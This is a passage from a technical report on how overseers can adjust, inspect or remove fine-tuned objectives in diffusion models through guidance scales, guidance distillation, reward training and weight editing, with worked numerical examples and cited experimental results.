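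Gains beyond $w=1$ were similarly modest for other models. A model trained to compose objects correctly scored 64.4% at $w=0$ and 93.2% at $w=1$, peaked at 94.4% at $w=1.4$, and declined slightly at higher $w$. A model trained to fill in missing parts of pictures also peaked at $w=1.4$.

Black and colleagues' two file-size models show the effect of a large $w$ more clearly, because their reward can be measured exactly. Jin and colleagues generated 180 animal pictures at each setting and divided each picture's JPEG size by that of the base model's picture. For the model trained to make large files, this ratio was 1.14 at $w=0.4$, 1.35 at $w=1$ and 1.43 at $w=1.6$, but fell to 1.37 at $w=3$. For the model trained to make small files, it fell from 0.45 at $w=1$ to 0.18 at $w=1.6$ and barely changed at higher $w$.

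If sampling followed the tilt exactly, the average reward could never fall as $w$ rises, because its rate of change is the reward's variance divided by $\alpha$. The drop from 1.43 to 1.37 therefore shows that the theory no longer describes the sampler at that point. The theory is only a loose guide to these two models anyway, because DDPO uses no KL penalty and so has no $\alpha$.

The control also works on models whose objective is hard to read from their implicit reward. Kang and colleagues found that the implicit reward of a released Diffusion-DPO version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was no better than chance at picking the picture people preferred. Jin and colleagues used a released model of the same type, and its pictures scored higher on PickScore than the base model's in 72.7% of comparisons at $w=1$ and 76.6% at $w=2.4$.

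### A quadratic reward, where the control overshoots

The match at every noise level in the linear example is a special case. Suppose the base model is still $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, but the reward is $r(x) = -x^2/2$, which favours numbers near zero, and $\alpha = 1$. The tilted density is proportional to $\exp(-x^2/2 - x^2/2)$, so the fine-tuned model is $\mathcal{N}(0,\tfrac12)$. An overseer who sets $w=2$ wants the model that training with $\alpha=\tfrac12$ would have produced, which is $\mathcal{N}(0,\tfrac13)$.

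All the scores are multiples of $-x$, so comparing their coefficients is enough. With added noise of variance $v$, the base model's coefficient is $1/(1+v)$ and the fine-tuned model's is $1/(\tfrac12+v)$. The combined coefficient is $2/(\tfrac12+v) - 1/(1+v)$, and the correct coefficient is $1/(\tfrac13+v)$.

| Noise variance $v$ | Combined score, $w=2$ | Correct score for $\alpha/2$ |
|---|---|---|
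| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.321 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.107 |

The combined score is exact at zero noise and pulls too hard toward zero everywhere else. Sampling passes through all the noise levels, so the errors accumulate. Starting from very high noise and solving the sampler's equation for the variance of the finished samples gives these results:

| $w$ | Intended variance | Sampler with fresh noise | Deterministic sampler |
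|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.693 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.292 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.194 | 0.125 |

The ideal model would have a variance of 0.25 at $w=3$, so an overseer who sets $w=2$ with the deterministic sampler gets a strength of 3. When $w$ is below 1, the strength is instead lower than the setting, but the error is much smaller. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, found the same pattern for ordinary classifier-free guidance on bell curves, where deterministic and random samplers produced different variances and neither matched the intended one. When they tried a distribution with two separate clusters, the guided samples no longer had the intended shape, so correcting $w$ wouldn't have fixed them.

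The cause is the order of two operations. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) works this out for guidance toward a condition, and the same calculation applies with $\exp(r/\alpha)$ in place of the condition's probability. The correct and the combined corrections are

$$\nabla\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\bigl[e^{wr(x_0)/\alpha}\,\big|\,x_t\bigr] \qquad\text{and}\qquad w\,\nabla\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\bigl[e^{r(x_0)/\alpha}\,\big|\,x_t\bigr]$$

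The first raises the reward factor to the power $w$ and then averages over the possible finished samples. The second takes the average before raising it to the power $w$. They agree at zero noise, where only one finished sample is possible.

*Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) expresses the correct score with the Rényi divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Translated to this case, the combined score lacks the term

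$$(w-1)\,\nabla_{x_t} R_w\bigl(p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_0\mid x_t)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_0\mid x_t)\bigr)$$

where $R_w$ compares the two models' forecasts of the finished sample. In the quadratic example at noise variance 1, this term is $x_t/12$, which is exactly the gap between 0.833 and 0.75. With the linear reward the two forecasts are equally far apart at every $x_t$, so the gradient is zero and the combined score needs no correction. For an image model, the overseer would have to average over many finished pictures at every step to compute the term, which is far more work than the sampling itself.

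### Comparison with models trained at other strengths

The direct way to test how much the approximation matters in practice is to train models at several KL coefficients and see whether a combined sampler imitates them. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues did this in *DeRaDiff* (2026) with SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model. They fine-tuned it with Diffusion-DPO at six KL coefficients from 500 to 10,000, and used each fine-tuned model together with the base model to imitate the others. Because both models add the same noise at each step, their rule for mixing the two models' Gaussian steps reduces to the formula above.

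For $w$ between 0 and 1, the combined sampler's average scores differed from the retrained models' by less than 0.5% on three automatic measures. This is weak evidence that the sampler reproduces the effect of retraining, because the retrained models hardly differ from one another. Increasing the penalty from 2,000 to 10,000 lowered the average PickScore from 0.2313 to 0.2308. The combined sampler's score differed from the lower value by about 0.0002, nearly half the change it was supposed to reproduce.

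The errors were larger when $w$ exceeded 1. Starting from the model trained at 2,000, the sampler scored 0.2296 when imitating the model trained at 1,000, which itself scored 0.2314, and 0.2243 when imitating the model trained at 500, which itself scored 0.2273. PickScore falls when the penalty becomes too weak, so these low scores would be expected if the control overshoots, as in the quadratic example. Manujith and colleagues suggest instead that the mixed Gaussian may no longer have a valid covariance when $w$ exceeds 1, but this can only happen if the two models add different amounts of noise, and theirs add the same amount.

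Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Diffusion Blend*, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on ImageReward, a network that scores how well a picture fits its prompt. They trained on just 25 prompts so that training could converge and the tilt would describe the result fairly well. On 1,000 new prompts, the combined sampler's average reward closely followed that of the retrained models for $w$ up to 2.

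They justify the formula by replacing $\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(r/\alpha)]$ with the plain average $\mathbb{E}[r/\alpha]$, which is proportional to $w$. Their bound on the resulting error is small when the noisy image already largely determines the reward, and grows when $\alpha$ is very small. The method is therefore least trustworthy for models that developers fine-tuned hard with little penalty, which are probably the ones an overseer worries about most.

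### Weakening an objective without knowing it

Manujith and colleagues tested something close to this worrying case. Their models trained with weak penalties produced pictures with exaggerated colour and contrast. For each of three such models, they chose $w$ to imitate the healthy model trained at 2,000. They then measured the distance between the two sets of pictures with FID, which compares image features and is lower for more similar sets.

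| Penalty strength in training | $w$ | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.125 | 72.98 | 50.71 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 61.61 | 47.13 |
| 750 | 0.375 | 50.04 | 48.43 |

The combined sampler repaired part of the damage without needing a description of it. The remaining distances look large, probably in part because the sample is small. FID computed from 1,000 pictures is well above zero even for two sets from the same model. All three models ended up at about the same distance, which is consistent with this explanation.

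An overseer who only wants to remove the objective can use the base model they already had, which is what $w=0$ gives. Adjusting $w$ helps when the fine-tuned model also has abilities worth keeping, but lowering it shrinks the entire score difference, so it weakens a hidden preference and a useful skill together. In the text-rendering model, $w=0.4$ undoes 40% of the loss in aesthetic score but also 30% of the gain in accuracy. If developers had trained a safety behaviour and an unwanted bias in the same run, setting $w=0.5$ would weaken both.

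The control also applies only during sampling and doesn't change the released weights, so anyone who runs the fine-tuned model normally gets the full effect of the objective.

A working control also does not identify the objective, because the reward does not appear in the formula. Raising $w$ and watching which measurements improve can point to the wrong objective. Jin and colleagues used a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that Liu and colleagues had trained to raise PickScore. Its pictures at $w=2.4$ had a higher PickScore than those at $w=1$ in 73% of comparisons, but a higher aesthetic score in 79%. An overseer who picked the measurement that improved most often would wrongly conclude that the developers had trained for aesthetics.

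Raising $w$ is still a reasonable way to look for clues to the objective. Diffusion-DPO often changes pictures too subtly for people to notice, and exaggerating the change can make it visible. With the small-file model at $w=1.6$, the files are less than a fifth of their normal size, and someone comparing the pictures would surely notice how little detail was left. But raising $w$ also magnifies the networks' errors, so an odd feature that appears only at high $w$ may have nothing to do with the objective.

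### Several rewards, with a separate control for each

Developers can avoid some of this bluntness by fine-tuning separately for each reward. If $s_i$ is the score of the model trained on reward $r_i$, the sampler can use

$$s = s_{\text{base}} + \sum_i w_i\,(s_i - s_{\text{base}})$$

to approximate a model trained on $\sum_i w_i r_i$. Cheng and colleagues tested this rule with weights that add up to one. They fine-tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for fit to the prompt and another for aesthetics, each with $\alpha = 0.1$, and compared the combination with models trained directly on the weighted sum.

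| Model, with equal weights on the two rewards | Fit to prompt | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| The two fine-tuned models, combined during sampling | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| One model trained on the weighted sum | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The two scores sum to 0.48 in both of the last two rows, so combining the models lost nothing overall, though the balance between the scores differed slightly. Combining models also worked when the rewards conflicted. A model trained only to make small files scored 1.52 on compressibility and −0.40 on aesthetics. Combining it equally with the aesthetics model gave 1.00 and 0.18. With four rewards, the average improvement over the base model was nearly as large as with two, and far larger than the improvement from averaging the models' weights instead of their outputs.

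An overseer with a separately trained model for each objective can reduce the weight on one objective without changing the others, or inspect each score difference by itself. This depends on choices the developers made before training, because training once on the sum of several rewards gives only one score difference, and no value of $w$ can separate it into the contributions of the individual rewards.

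Running two networks also doubles the computation, which raised the time per picture from 5.5 to 11.1 seconds. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by running only one of the fine-tuned models at each step, choosing model $i$ at random with probability $w_i$. They prove that, in the limit of many small steps, the samples have the same distribution as when the sampler averages the models. In their tests, a picture took 5.6 seconds, with nearly the same rewards. The weights must be probabilities, so this method can't exaggerate an objective. It should still be able to weaken one by choosing the fine-tuned model with probability $w$ and the base model otherwise.

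### Policies that keep the control by design

For robots, *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) builds the control in during training. Its method, CFGRL, trains a single flow matching policy on recorded behaviour, with an extra input that marks each action as good or bad. A separately trained value function supplies the marks, and an action counts as good if its advantage, $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, is at least zero. As in classifier-free guidance, the mark is sometimes left blank, so the same network also learns to imitate all the recorded behaviour, good or bad. During sampling, the prediction with a blank mark replaces the base model's, and the prediction with a good mark replaces the fine-tuned model's.

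Frans and colleagues prove that multiplying a policy's action probabilities by any non-negative function that increases with the advantage never lowers its expected return. Raising the function to a power $w$ keeps it increasing, so in the ideal case every value of $w$ is at least as good as plain imitation. The user can choose the strength $w$ after a single training run, whereas the methods they compared theirs with need a new run for each strength.

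Their good-or-bad mark exposes the same approximation as the quadratic reward. The function it implies equals 1 for good actions and 0 for bad ones, and raising 1 or 0 to a positive power changes nothing. An exact sampler would therefore produce the same policy at every $w$ above zero. In practice, changing $w$ did change performance, probably because a half-denoised action could still end up good or bad. If it has a 50% chance of ending up good, a sampler at $w=2$ treats the chance as 25%. It therefore steers away from doubtful actions more strongly than an exact sampler would, and this error seems to help here.

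In a second version, the extra input is a goal the robot should reach, and the method needs no value function. At $w=0$ the goal doesn't affect the policy, and $w=1$ is ordinary goal-conditioned imitation. Frans and colleagues compared $w=1$ with $w=3$ on 24 simulated tasks. The success rate was higher at $w=3$ on 17 tasks, lower on three and the same on four. It rose from 4% to 30% in a giant maze, and from 13% to 37% in a task where the robot moves a cube using camera images. It fell from 46% to 41% in a maze with teleporters.

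This design helps an overseer more than a pair of finished models does, because the overseer doesn't need to obtain a separate base model and, in the goal version, the objective is an input that anyone can read and change. But as with Diffuser, setting $w=0$ does not remove any bad behavior learned from the recordings.

The good-or-bad mark gives the overseer the control but not the objective. Sampling doesn't use the value function that determined which actions were good, so a developer can release the policy without it. The overseer would then have to compare the network's two predictions to work out what "good" meant. Even a perfect comparison would show only which actions had counted as good, because the mark doesn't record how good they were.

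## Distillation experiments: what happens to the guidance scale

Classifier-free guidance evaluates the network twice at every step, which doubles the compute needed for sampling. Guidance distillation removes the second evaluation by training a *student* network to produce in one evaluation what the guided *teacher* produces in two. The pictures stay much the same, but the overseer may lose the guidance scale $w$, which gave an easy way to turn guidance down or see what it adds.

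### Students with an adjustable scale and students without

Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022), in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, introduced the procedure. The trainer takes an image, adds noise at a random level, and draws a value of $w$ at random from a chosen range. The teacher runs twice on the noisy image, once with the prompt and once with a blank, and the guidance formula combines its two predictions. The student runs once, and training reduces the squared distance between its output and the teacher's combined one:

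$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl\|\hat x_{\text{student}}(x_t,t,c,w) - \bigl[\hat x(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\bigl(\hat x(x_t,t,c) - \hat x(x_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr)\bigr]\Bigr\|^2$$

Here $\hat x$ is a prediction of the clean image, which converts linearly into a score. The student starts as a copy of the teacher's conditional model, with a few new weights through which $w$ enters the network in much the same way as the noise level. (Meng and colleagues count $w$ from zero. The values given here are one higher than theirs, so that $w=1$ still means no guidance.)

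A second stage reduces the number of steps. A new student learns to do in one step what the previous student does in two, and the trainer repeats this until only a few steps remain.

Meng and colleagues also trained separate students, each for a single value of $w$, so these students don't need $w$ as an input. They compared the FID (lower is better) of both kinds of student with the teacher's on small ImageNet images.

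| $w$ | Teacher, 1,024 steps | One adjustable student, 16 steps | A separate student for each $w$, 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92 | 2.44 | 2.97 |
| 1.3 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 9.84 | 9.99 | 10.34 |
| 5 | 23.94 | 26.53 | 27.40 |

In these experiments, students with an adjustable guidance scale were at least as good as students with a fixed one, except in single-step sampling, where the fixed students did better at three of the four scales. A developer who releases a fixed student could therefore usually have released an adjustable one that was just as good.

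The second stage causes a different problem for inspection. Given pure noise, an ordinary diffusion model predicts a blurred average of all the pictures the noise could become. A one-step student returns a finished picture instead, so the formulas that convert a prediction into a score no longer apply to it. An overseer who wants to compare scores should ask for the student from the end of the first stage.

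### Why a fixed scale hides the two predictions

Suppose a student trained at $w=2$ returns 5 for some noisy sample. The teacher's conditional prediction could have been 3 and its unconditional prediction 1, since $1 + 2\times(3-1) = 5$. They could also have been 4 and 3, since $3 + 2\times(4-3) = 5$. Without guidance, the first teacher predicts 3 and the second predicts 4, and the prompt moves their predictions by 2 and 1 respectively. Running the student again with the same prompt and sample doesn't show which teacher it was trained on, because it returns 5 every time.

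A student that accepts $w$ provides a second number. If it returns 3 at $w=1$ and 5 at $w=2$, each unit of $w$ adds 2, so the unconditional prediction, at $w=0$, must be 1. In general, if the outputs at $w_1$ and $w_2$ are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the unconditional prediction is

$$u = \frac{w_2\,s_1 - w_1\,s_2}{w_2 - w_1}$$

The choice of $w$ values matters because the student's outputs are never exact. If each output can be off by 0.1, the estimate can be off by 0.3 when it comes from $w=1$ and $w=2$, by 0.9 when it comes from $w=4$ and $w=5$, and by only 0.15 when it comes from $w=1$ and $w=5$.

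The overseer can check the result without the teacher. In the example, the student should return 7 at $w=3$. If it returns 6.5, it isn't following the formula and the extrapolation is doubtful. The estimate of $u$ should also be the same for every prompt, because an unconditional prediction doesn't depend on the prompt.

A fixed student can keep the missing information if the developer plans for it. In *Target-Driven Distillation*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) replace a share of the training prompts with blanks and apply no guidance to those. Given a blank prompt, the student in the example would return 1, and an overseer who knows that the training scale was 2 can work out the conditional prediction as $1 + (5-1)/2 = 3$. Without the training scale, the overseer learns only that the prompt raises the prediction, not by how much. Wang, Guo and colleagues chose this design because high training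 scales gave pictures with excessive contrast and little complexity, and the blank-prompt prediction lets users approximate milder guidance without retraining.

### FLUX.1-dev

FLUX.1-dev, a released image generator with 12 billion parameters, is a distilled student that takes the guidance scale $w$ as an input. In *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat its output as approximately what the guidance formula gives for $w \ge 1$, then set $w=0$ to obtain an unconditional prediction. This relies on the formula holding exactly, which they assume but do not measure, and on it holding at $w=0$, which is outside their stated range.

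Their experiments provide some indirect support. They built a sampler that queries FLUX.1-dev at $w=0$ as well as at the user's scale. With 60 network evaluations per picture, it raised the average ImageReward on one set of prompts from 0.93 to 1.02. The output at $w=0$ is evidently useful for steering, but it could be useful without matching what the teacher would have predicted for a blank prompt.

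Zhou, Gu and colleagues (2025) had more trouble with the guidance input in *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models*. They compress image generators to four steps with a method designed for separate conditional and unconditional predictions. FID hardly changed for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, from 20.81 to 21.10, but rose from 22.89 to 27.86 for FLUX.1-dev. They attribute part of the gap to FLUX.1-dev's learned guidance input and its lack of an explicit unconditional prediction. Other differences may have contributed, since they made almost no adjustments for this model. On ImageReward, however, the four-step version of FLUX.1-dev beat the original.

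Anyone with the weights can run both checks from the previous example on FLUX.1-dev. If the outputs at three scales are not evenly spaced, or if the prediction at $w=0$ changes with the prompt, an overseer shouldn't treat the prediction at $w=0$ as the unconditional one.

### Errors that cancel at the training scale

Some students keep separate predictions with and without the prompt, and the sampler still combines them at a scale the user sets. Whether scales other than the training scale work properly depends on what the training loss compares. In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates its own noisy samples and learns to match the teacher's predictions on them. The obvious loss compares the two models' guided outputs at one training scale. Suppose that scale is 2 and the teacher predicts 3 with the prompt and 1 without it. A student that predicts 4 with the prompt and 3 without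 it has no error, because both guided outputs are 5. But at $w=1$ the student returns 4 instead of 3, and at $w=3$ it returns 6 instead of 7.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance in On-Policy Diffusion Distillation*, call this *branch ambiguity*. If $e_c$ and $e_u$ are the student's errors in the conditional and unconditional predictions, the loss is zero whenever

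$$w\,e_c + (1-w)\,e_u = 0$$

and infinitely many pairs of errors satisfy this.

The ambiguity did no harm when teacher and student received the same inputs. Li and colleagues distilled a model specialised in rendering text in images, using a training scale of 4.5, and both errors shrank together. At that scale, the teacher scored 94.09% for text accuracy and the student 94.11%. At $w=1$, they scored 75.24% and 73.87%. A large drop at low guidance therefore doesn't by itself indicate branch ambiguity, since the teacher's accuracy may drop just as far.

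The result was very different when the teacher had information that the student lacked. In a video experiment, the teacher received the target pose for every frame and the student received it for only four. The teacher's second prediction omitted the text prompt but kept the poses, so it also relied on information the student didn't have. Li and colleagues trained at a guidance scale of 5 and measured FVD, the video counterpart of FID.

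| Scale during sampling | Student trained on guided outputs only | Student trained with separate matching |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.44 | 58.65 |
| 3 | 134.09 | 55.85 |
| 1 | 507.70 | 60.97 |

The student in the right-hand column was trained with separate loss terms for matching the conditional prediction and for matching the difference between the two predictions. Both terms can be zero only if the student matches both predictions exactly. An overseer who tested the other student at its usual scale of 5 would have found slightly worse videos and no sign of the collapse at $w=1$.

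Branch ambiguity can also mislead an overseer looking for a trained objective. In the numerical example, the conditional predictions of teacher and student differ by 1, which looks like something training added, yet at $w=2$ the two models behave identically. It's safer to compare guided outputs at the scale people use, and then at other scales.

### Folding guidance into the conditional prediction

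Matching the predictions separately is not always enough. In *GFD-OPD*, Zhang, Teng and colleagues (2026) distilled Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large into the much smaller Medium version. The student couldn't reproduce either prediction exactly, and guidance multiplied the error in the difference between them by 4.5.

The measurements show how cancellation can reduce the error in the guided output. When teacher and student were the same size and training compared their guided outputs, the error was 0.092 in the unconditional prediction and 0.032 in the difference, or 0.144 after multiplication by 4.5. Unrelated errors would have combined to about 0.17, but these partly cancelled, leaving an error of only 0.106 in the guided output. With the large teacher and separate matching, the unconditional error fell to 0.053, but the error in the difference was 0.041, or about 0.18 after multiplication. Very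 little of this cancelled, so the error in the guided output was 0.178.

Zhang and colleagues therefore train the student's conditional prediction to match the teacher's *guided* output directly, and leave the unconditional prediction out of the loss. Adding this change to standard on-policy distillation raised text accuracy from 0.908 to 0.954 and an automatic measure of human preference from 9.18 to 11.19.

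The student still has a guidance scale, but it affects the output differently. If the teacher's conditional prediction is 3 and its unconditional prediction is 1, guidance at $w=2$ gives 5, so the folded student's conditional prediction should be 5. Its unconditional prediction drifts in the same direction, because both come from the same weights, and might end up at 4.8. Setting $w=1$ then gives the full guided output instead of an unguided one. Setting $w=2$ gives 5.2, and $w=0$ gives 4.8, where the teacher would have given 1.

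Zhang and colleagues sample at $w=2$ because the folded prediction had only 97% to 98% of the teacher's strength, and the small extra push from guidance brought it to about 100%. When they also trained the unconditional prediction to match the teacher's, which would make it meaningful to an overseer, the push at $w=2$ doubled in size and took the pictures further from the teacher's.

### Reward training in place of guidance

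Distillation copies the effect of guidance. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves guidance out and uses a reward to replace its effect. Training starts from the conditional model alone, which performs badly. On GenEval, the object-placement test used for Flow-GRPO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.63 with guidance and 0.24 without it.

The method generates pictures and turns each reward into a number $r$ between 0 and 1, which acts as the probability that the picture counts as good. It then adds noise to the finished pictures again and trains on them with the loss

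$$r\,\bigl\|(1-\beta)v_{\text{old}} + \beta v_\theta - v\bigr\|^2 + (1-r)\,\bigl\|(1+\beta)v_{\text{old}} - \beta v_\theta - v\bigr\|^2$$

where $v$ is the velocity that leads to the picture in question, $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that generated the pictures, $v_\theta$ is the prediction in training, and $\beta$ controls the size of the change. Suppose that half of the pictures that could lie behind a noisy sample are good, with an average velocity of 3, and the other half are bad, with an average of 1. The old model predicts 2. With $\beta=1$, the first term pulls the new prediction toward 3. The second term takes the bad pictures' velocity and reflects it about the old prediction, which gives $2\times 2 - 1 = 3$, so it pulls the same way.

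Zheng and colleagues see classifier-free guidance as a version of the same push that is fixed in advance, with the conditional prediction standing for good pictures and the unconditional prediction for bad ones. With GenEval as the only reward, their model's GenEval score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 training iterations, without guidance at any point. Flow-GRPO used guidance and took more than 5,000 iterations to reach 0.95.

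However, the reward replaces guidance only for what it measures. *GuidanceNFT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used DiffusionNFT to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for text accuracy alone. Without guidance, the trained model reached 0.971 on text but only 0.035 on GenEval, far below the original model's 0.283 without guidance. It could write the requested words but leave out the scene around them.

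This makes a score difference harder to interpret. If an overseer subtracts the original model's conditional prediction from the trained model's, the result includes both any general improvement that guidance used to provide and any effect specific to the reward. Subtracting the original model's guided prediction would probably isolate the reward's effect better, but the overseer would have to choose a guidance scale $w$, since the trained model has none to copy. As with Kang and colleagues' changing reference model, no single KL coefficient relates the result to the original.

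Adding guidance afterwards doesn't restore what is missing. Liu, Li and colleagues trained for three rewards and measured each one with and without guidance.

| Reward used in training | DiffusionNFT, $w=1$ | DiffusionNFT, $w=4$ | GuidanceNFT, $w=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.900 | 0.657 | 0.914 |
| Text accuracy | 0.971 | 0.192 | 0.975 |
| Three learned image scores, combined | 1.519 | 1.495 | 1.528 |

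In the model trained for text, raising guidance to 4 destroyed most of the trained ability. Raising $w$ between a base and a fine-tuned model can exaggerate the objective, but an overseer who raised guidance here hoping for the same effect would have wrongly concluded that text was not the objective.

GuidanceNFT keeps guidance on during reward training and scores the guided pictures. Running DiffusionNFT unchanged on guided pictures made the reward collapse. The loss requires its reference, $v_{\text{old}}$, to be the average velocity of the pictures being scored, but the average velocity of guided pictures equals neither the conditional prediction nor the guided one. Suppose a quarter of the pictures are good, and that good pictures have velocity 3 and the rest have velocity 1, as before. The correct reference is their average, 1.5, and the intended change is 0.75. If the reference is too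 high by 1, the loss adds an error of 0.5 to the change. Liu, Li and colleagues solve this by training an auxiliary network on the guided pictures to estimate the correct reference, and updating it as the pictures change.

The resulting rewards are only slightly higher than DiffusionNFT's without guidance. The largest improvements are in abilities the reward didn't measure. The GuidanceNFT model trained for text scored 0.488 on GenEval, compared with 0.035 for DiffusionNFT, though the original model with guidance scored 0.636. The guidance scale also still works, at least near the value used in training.

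GuidanceNFT also works on models that never had an adjustable scale. One such method, Model Guidance, trains the conditional prediction toward a guided target from the start, using a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If training succeeds perfectly, the network's ordinary output equals guidance at $w = 1/(1-\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 0.5$ corresponds to $w = 2$. No setting turns this guidance off, but the network still has an unconditional prediction, so an overseer who knows $\lambda$ can in principle invert the formula, as with Wang, Guo and colleagues' student.

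### Adapters that leave the base model intact

Most of the losses so far come from overwriting the network that made the two predictions. Jensen and Sadat (2025), in *Efficient Distillation of Classifier-Free Guidance using Adapters*, avoid this by freezing the base model and training small extra modules beside its attention layers. Each module receives the guidance scale, the noise level and the prompt, and adds its output to that of the frozen layer:

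$$\tilde f(Z,w,t,c) = f(Z,t,c) + g(Z,w,t,c)$$

where $Z$ is the layer's input, $f$ is the frozen layer and $g$ is the adapter. The adapters add 1% to 5% to the number of parameters. With them, the model imitates guided sampling in one evaluation per step, at any $w$ in the trained range. Without them, it is exactly the original model, and the user can apply ordinary guidance again.

Jensen and Sadat also changed the training samples. Meng and colleagues add noise to real images, but guided sampling produces rather different noisy samples, so a student can be inaccurate on the samples that occur during generation. Jensen and Sadat run the guided teacher first, store every noisy sample and guided prediction, and train the adapters on those. For their text-to-image models they needed only 500 prompts, with guidance scales between 1 and 12. Because the teacher doesn't have to be in memory during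 training, they could distil SDXL, which has 2.6 billion parameters, on a single consumer graphics card. The adapted models matched ordinary guidance on automatic measures of quality, with half the computation.

The same choice limits where an overseer can trust the adapters. They learned the effect of guidance only along guided paths, so they may be inaccurate on other noisy samples. Because the base model is still available, the overseer can compute the true guided prediction at any sample and measure the adapters' error.

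### Negative prompts

Many users replace the blank prompt with a *negative prompt*, which describes what they want to avoid, so that guidance steers the image away from it. A student that makes only one prediction per step has no second prediction in which to use the negative prompt.

A user can still apply a negative prompt to a student with an adjustable scale. At $w=1$ the student returns the ordinary conditional prediction for any text, so the user can run it on the prompt and the negative prompt separately and combine the results in the usual way. This requires the second evaluation that distillation was supposed to eliminate. A student with a fixed scale always returns predictions that already contain guidance. Subtracting its output for the negative prompt from its output for the wanted prompt still gives the right direction, multiplied by the training scale, but reproducing the original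 result exactly would also require the unconditional prediction. Both calculations follow from the guidance formula and assume a student that has not yet gone through step reduction.

| Design | Guidance scale | Unconditional prediction | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student with $w$ as an input | Kept within the trained range | Recoverable by extrapolation | Possible with a second evaluation |
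| Student trained at one $w$ | Lost | Lost, unless training included unguided blank prompts | No exact equivalent without the unconditional prediction |
| On-policy student with both predictions | Kept, but may fail away from the training scale | Kept, possibly with a hidden error | Still accepted, with the same risk |
| GFD-OPD | Only a small correction remains | Drifts away from the teacher's | Accepted, but no longer acts as in the teacher |
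| DiffusionNFT | Not used; raising it can destroy the trained ability | Not trained, but altered through shared weights | Accepted, with the same danger |
| GuidanceNFT on a model with ordinary guidance | Kept | Still part of sampling | Still accepted |
| Adapters on a frozen base model | Kept as an input | Available with the adapters off | Available with the adapters off |

These entries describe what an overseer can do with the released model alone. With access to the teacher as well, an overseer can compute the teacher's conditional and unconditional predictions at any noisy sample and see exactly what guidance contributed there, even if the student has a fixed scale. This separates the effect of guidance from whatever else changed during distillation, though it doesn't give the student a working scale.

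## Weight-editing experiments: adapters, interpolation and subtraction

An edit to the weights changes the model itself, whereas a guidance scale acts only during sampling. Every such edit works on the weight difference (the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights). An overseer can subtract or shrink this difference without knowing the reward. How well this works depends mostly on which files the developers kept.

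### Taking the change out

If the LoRA adapter is still in its own file, removing it takes no computation, because the user can load the base model alone and get exactly the base model's outputs. But this removes only what is in the file. Developers could merge one objective into the "base" weights they ship and supply another as an adapter, so an overseer should compare the shipped base with an independent copy.

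If the developers merged the adapter, an overseer who has the base weights can subtract them from the merged weights to recover the product $BA$, up to rounding, and store it as an adapter again. Subtraction works just as well when the developers trained all the weights, but the difference then usually takes as much storage as the model.

Rounding can erase much of an adapter's effect in a compressed model. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) reports that when an adapter was merged into a language model with 4-bit weights, only 34% of its effect survived in an attention layer and 2% in a dense layer, because most of the changes were smaller than the gap between neighbouring 4-bit values. For example, if the allowed values are 0.01 apart and the adapter raises a weight of 0.53 by 0.001, the merged model still stores 0.53. If an overseer then subtracts the adapter, the result is 0.529,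 which is below the base weight of 0.53. Restoring the original base file is safer for such a model.

When developers merge two objectives into the same weights, the overseer recovers only the sum of the two changes. Many pairs of adapters have the same sum:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

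All four matrices on the right have rank one, so each could be a complete adapter, and an overseer can't tell from the sum which pair the developers trained. An overseer who has one of the two adapter files can subtract it and keep the other change. But if the developers trained the second adapter on a model that already contained the first, removing only the first leaves a combination nobody trained or tested.

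### Scaling the weights and scaling the outputs

Instead of removing the change, the overseer can multiply it by a number $\lambda$:

$$W_\lambda = W + \lambda\,(W' - W)$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the base model, and $\lambda=1$ gives the fine-tuned one. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) notes that interpolating between base and fine-tuned weights is the same as scaling a LoRA update. $\lambda$ has to multiply the product $BA$, because halving both $A$ and $B$ would leave only a quarter of the change.

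The setting acts differently from the similar-looking $w$ that multiplies the score difference when a sampler combines two models, because layers multiply one another's effects. For example, if a network multiplies its input by two weights, both equal to 1, and fine-tuning raises each weight by 1, the output for an input of 1 rises from 1 to 4.

| Strength | Output after scaling the weight change | Output after scaling the output change |
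|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 7 |

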